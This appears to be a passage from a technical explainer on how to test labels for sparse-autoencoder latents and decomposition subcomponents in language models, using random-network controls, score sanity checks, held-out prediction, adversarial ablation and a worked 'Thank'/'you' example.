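Latents from a random network can get good labels because the network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time. A latent can then fire only on "cheese", which makes the label "the word 'cheese'" accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, but in randomised ones the latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still capture a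 great deal that trained models have learned, but that a high average score doesn't prove it.

A good score is therefore weak evidence that "fires on 'Thank'" describes something the network learned. The output claim should be harder to match by accident, because a randomised model's predictions have no sensible relation to the text. The pairing of "Thank" with "you" would probably disappear in such a model, although Heap and colleagues didn't test logit lists.

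*SAEBench* (2025), a later set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, partly qualifies this result. It made a similar comparison on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using detection instead of fuzzing, and found slightly higher label scores for the trained model. The trained model also did much better on sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can identify a known concept, but worse on a test of targeted changes to concepts. The benchmarks were meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model, so differences between models are hard to interpret.

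Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the latents' output directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder, which determines the inputs that activate each latent, was random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

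One of their restricted versions is less random than it sounds, because each output direction can move until its cosine similarity to its random start falls to 0.8. At that limit, the part of the direction at right angles to the start has 0.6 of the total length, so training can still change the direction substantially.

The choice of score also matters. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using images that come with concept labels. The paper's own matching scores fell sharply without training, but an existing score hardly changed. Anyone who runs a random control should first check that the score can detect a bad label.

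### Make sure the score can detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 scores by spoiling correct labels and checking whether the scores fell. They start with a neuron that fires only on pets and six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Two simple scores each miss one kind of mistake:

- Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label. It is perfect for "pet", but also for "animal", which is too broad.
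- Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. It is perfect for "pet", but also for "dog", which is too narrow.

Their two sanity checks generalise this example. The missing labels test randomly unmarks half of the samples that fit the correct label. The extra labels test marks random additional samples until the label covers twice as many. Either change makes the label worse, so a useful score should fall.

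Suppose a component fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. The correct label covers exactly those tokens, a broad one covers them and 1,000 others, and a narrow one covers only half of them. The scores are:

| Score | Correct label | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
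| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Intersection over union divides the number of tokens that both fit the label and activate the component by the number that do either. Accuracy barely changes from one label to another because most tokens neither fit the label nor activate the component, and accuracy counts all of those as successes.

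To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both of the tests Oikarinen and colleagues ran, on real neurons and on idealised ones. Only F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Most failures occurred on components that rarely fire, as sparse autoencoder latents are supposed to.

The choice of samples can also make a good score misleading. Correlation passed on random samples, but when half the samples were top activations, its score fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra labels test. In the example above, a test with 25 top tokens and 25 random ones would have only a 22% chance of including any of the broad label's 1,000 mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons could have high simulation scores but relatively low F1 scores.

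Tests that use text written from the label can show that this text activates the component, but not whether other inputs do too. If a component responds to three meanings, a label that names only one of them could therefore get a perfect score. The input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues and the scores for PRISM's labels both have this weakness.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, measuring how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The researchers consider passing the sanity checks a minimum requirement, and the checks cover only claims about inputs.

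### Predict samples that the label writer hasn't seen

A good score is misleading if the label was tested on the same samples used to write it. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for writing and testing. The safest way to split a dataset is by whole stories or documents, because near-duplicate passages could otherwise end up in both sets.

The tester writes the label from one half and uses it to predict which samples in the other half will activate the component. Two sets of samples are then needed, because misses and false alarms show up in different places:

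1. Take random samples on which the component is active and count how many fit the label. Those that don't are misses.
2. Take random samples that fit the label and count how many activate the component. Those that don't are false alarms.

Suppose the label fits 50 of 200 activating samples, and 90 of 100 samples that fit the label activate the component. Precision is high at 0.9, but recall is only 0.25, so F1 is 0.39. The label correctly describes some of what the component responds to but leaves out most of it.

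Random samples seldom settle a choice between two similar labels, because both usually lead to the same prediction. Examples that deliberately change one property at a time are more useful. If a latent might respond to people's names in general or only to names in contracts, the tester can put the same names in a passage from a novel. Including text from another collection also helps.

This step can catch labels that are too broad, too narrow or specific to one dataset, but it doesn't test whether the component affects the output. A component that fires on every "Thank" and nowhere else could pass even if later layers didn't use its activation.

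### Change the component and something comparable

To test the output claim, researchers have to change the component and compare the result with the effect of changing something else. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a pair of VPD subcomponents in the second layer's attention. The pair's weights suggested that together they direct attention to recent tokens. The team ablated the layer's query subcomponents one at a time, and only removing the one from this pair caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Without the other ablations, the drop could have been what happens when any query subcomponent is removed.

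The comparison should include random components of equal size, but matching only their length in weight space makes the test too easy. A random direction as long as an L3D subnetwork may still barely affect the output, because L3D selects directions with a large effect. A fairer test is to also scale the random direction until it changes the model's predictions by the same average amount as the subnetwork, then check whether the changes fall on the samples and tokens in the label. Comparing against other subnetworks from the same decomposition is a harder test still.

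The tests should cover unrelated samples as well as relevant ones. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v", where it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. In the circuit they traced, ablating one output subcomponent in the last layer's attention almost destroyed the prediction, while ablating the circuit's other output subcomponents in that layer lowered the probability only to 0.498. They think the first subcomponent helps set the typical size of the activations and has no special role in closing brackets. Ablating it only on bracket examples would appear to confirm a label about brackets.

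Two feed-forward subcomponents in the same circuit had more specific effects. Ablating one lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, ablating the other lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the probability moved to other symbols, such as ")". This suggests that the two help to choose the right kind of bracket, so "closes brackets" would be too broad a label for them.

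It also helps to test changes of several sizes in both directions, because thresholds, saturation and compensation can make a large change have different effects from a small one. A label that holds only for tiny changes shouldn't be used to predict the effect of an ablation. Even careful testing of individual changes can miss problems that appear only when changes are combined.

### Look for ablations that break the claim

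In VPD, a causal importance of 0 on a token marks a subcomponent as removable there. Removing all the subcomponents marked this way together isn't enough to test that label. If one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so neither is unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition with a separate made-up component for every training text. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and has zero importance everywhere else. Keeping only the important component gives perfect results, even though the decomposition is just a lookup table. Leaving other texts' components on exposes the problem, because they interfere with the output.

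VPD therefore tests many combinations of partial ablations. If *g* is a subcomponent's causal importance, its strength in a test is

g + (1 − g) · r,

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1, so the strength is never below *g*. The earlier method, SPD, picked *r* at random. VPD also uses an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts *r* to make the output as different from the original as possible.

Random and adversarial ablations can give very different results. If 500 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each raise a logit by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01, random partial ablations would typically shift the logit by about 0.09, because most of the effects cancel. An adversary could lower the logit by 5 by removing only the subcomponents that raise it.

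Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a decomposition without the adversary, keeping all other settings the same. Adversarial ablation of its supposedly unimportant subcomponents could then make the reconstruction worse than random, a problem that random ablations had not revealed. Similarly, in the bracket circuit, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">" when the researchers used the causal importances directly as strengths, but the same 14 failed completely under adversarial ablation.

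Training with the adversary helps, but a longer search still breaks the decomposition:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the ablated model does far worse than that baseline.

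It is unclear how much of this counts against the decomposition. In the example with 1,000 subcomponents, the tiny effects might be harmless noise that an adversary has lined up for one text. To make this harder, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same *r* for each subcomponent across all texts in an evaluation batch, so it has to find weaknesses that many texts share. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations someone might realistically perform.

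An adversarial test can show that a component matters where its label implies it doesn't. It doesn't test whether the label's wording describes the component well, because a subcomponent can have accurate causal importances but a bad description.

### Use the label to predict an edit

A more practical test is to use the label to plan a change that nobody has made before. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Colons, semicolons and equals signs usually have nothing to do with emoticons, so changing what the model predicts after every one of them would damage ordinary text.

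The researchers chose one of the six emoticon subcomponents in the third layer, which respond mainly to an emoticon's first character. They kept its input pattern but replaced its output vector with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o". If they had understood the input pattern correctly, the model should now predict "o" after the eyes of an emoticon, and its predictions elsewhere should change little.

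The edit pushed the model towards "o" in the intended places. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, first on the 20 tokens either side of each place where the subcomponent mattered, then on tokens from the whole dataset where it didn't matter.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. The additions learned to predict "o" in the same places while leaving nearby predictions alone. With only 10 training examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the edit on nearby tokens but a worse one across the dataset. With 947 examples, it was better on both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, from the company where several of the researchers work, says the edit's side effects are about as low as those of fine-tuning but acknowledges a gap in performance.

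The edit is good evidence that the researchers understood where this subcomponent is active, because their new prediction came true. It is much weaker evidence of what the subcomponent originally did to the output, since they replaced its output vector. A label such as "promotes emoticon completions" would need a separate test with the original vector in place. The researchers also call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. This one success can't be used to estimate how often such predictions would fail.

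### Testing "promotes 'you' after 'Thank'"

L3D's subnetwork 59 can show how the tests fit together. The following is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone has run.

The word "promotes" in the label implies a direction, but L3D chooses arbitrarily between a direction and its opposite. Before testing the label, the tester should use the writing half of the data to find which of the two raises the logit for "you" relative to its closest rival, then keep that choice for every later test. Measuring the gap between the two logits is better than measuring the probability of "you", which may already be too close to 1 to rise much.

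Subnetwork 59's label is likely to do badly on the test for misses. L3D used the subnetwork on 2.3% of samples in training, and children's stories surely don't contain "Thank" that often. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 held-out samples end in "Thank" and that all 30 are among the 230 with the highest scores. Precision would be perfect, but the label would miss the other 200, so recall would be only 13% and F1 about 0.23.

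Useful contrary examples would end in "wanted to thank", where "you" is less likely to come next, or in "I love" or "How are", where "you" is plausible without "Thank". Together they could show whether the subnetwork responds to the word "thank", to contexts where "you" is likely to come next, or to the combination. Adding "goodness" after "Thank" would not help, because the model makes its prediction before it processes the next word.

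| Test | What the label predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists for random directions and for a model with random weights | Few or none pair "Thank" with "you" | Such pairs are common |
| Held-out samples with high scores | Most end in "Thank" | Most end in something else |
| Held-out samples ending in "Thank" | Most have high scores | Many have low scores |
| Samples ending in "I love" or "How are" | Low scores | Scores as high as for "Thank" |
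| Small steps in the chosen direction | "You" gains on its closest rival after "Thank" | "You" often loses ground |
| Larger steps, both ways | "You" keeps gaining one way and losing the other | The effect soon stops or reverses |
| The same steps on unrelated text | Predictions barely change | They change as much as after "Thank" |
| Random directions and other subnetworks, scaled to the same average effect | They affect "you" after "Thank" much less | They affect it just as much |

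The tester could also combine each step with steps along other subnetworks, to see whether the effect on "you" depends on the others staying unchanged. VPD's adversarial ablations wouldn't apply directly, because L3D's subnetworks don't sum to the trained weights.

If the label failed only the test for misses, the tester could change it to "promotes 'you' after 'Thank', among other roles" and look for the other roles among the samples the original label missed. The tester would then have used the held-out half to write the new label, so testing that label would require a third set of stories.
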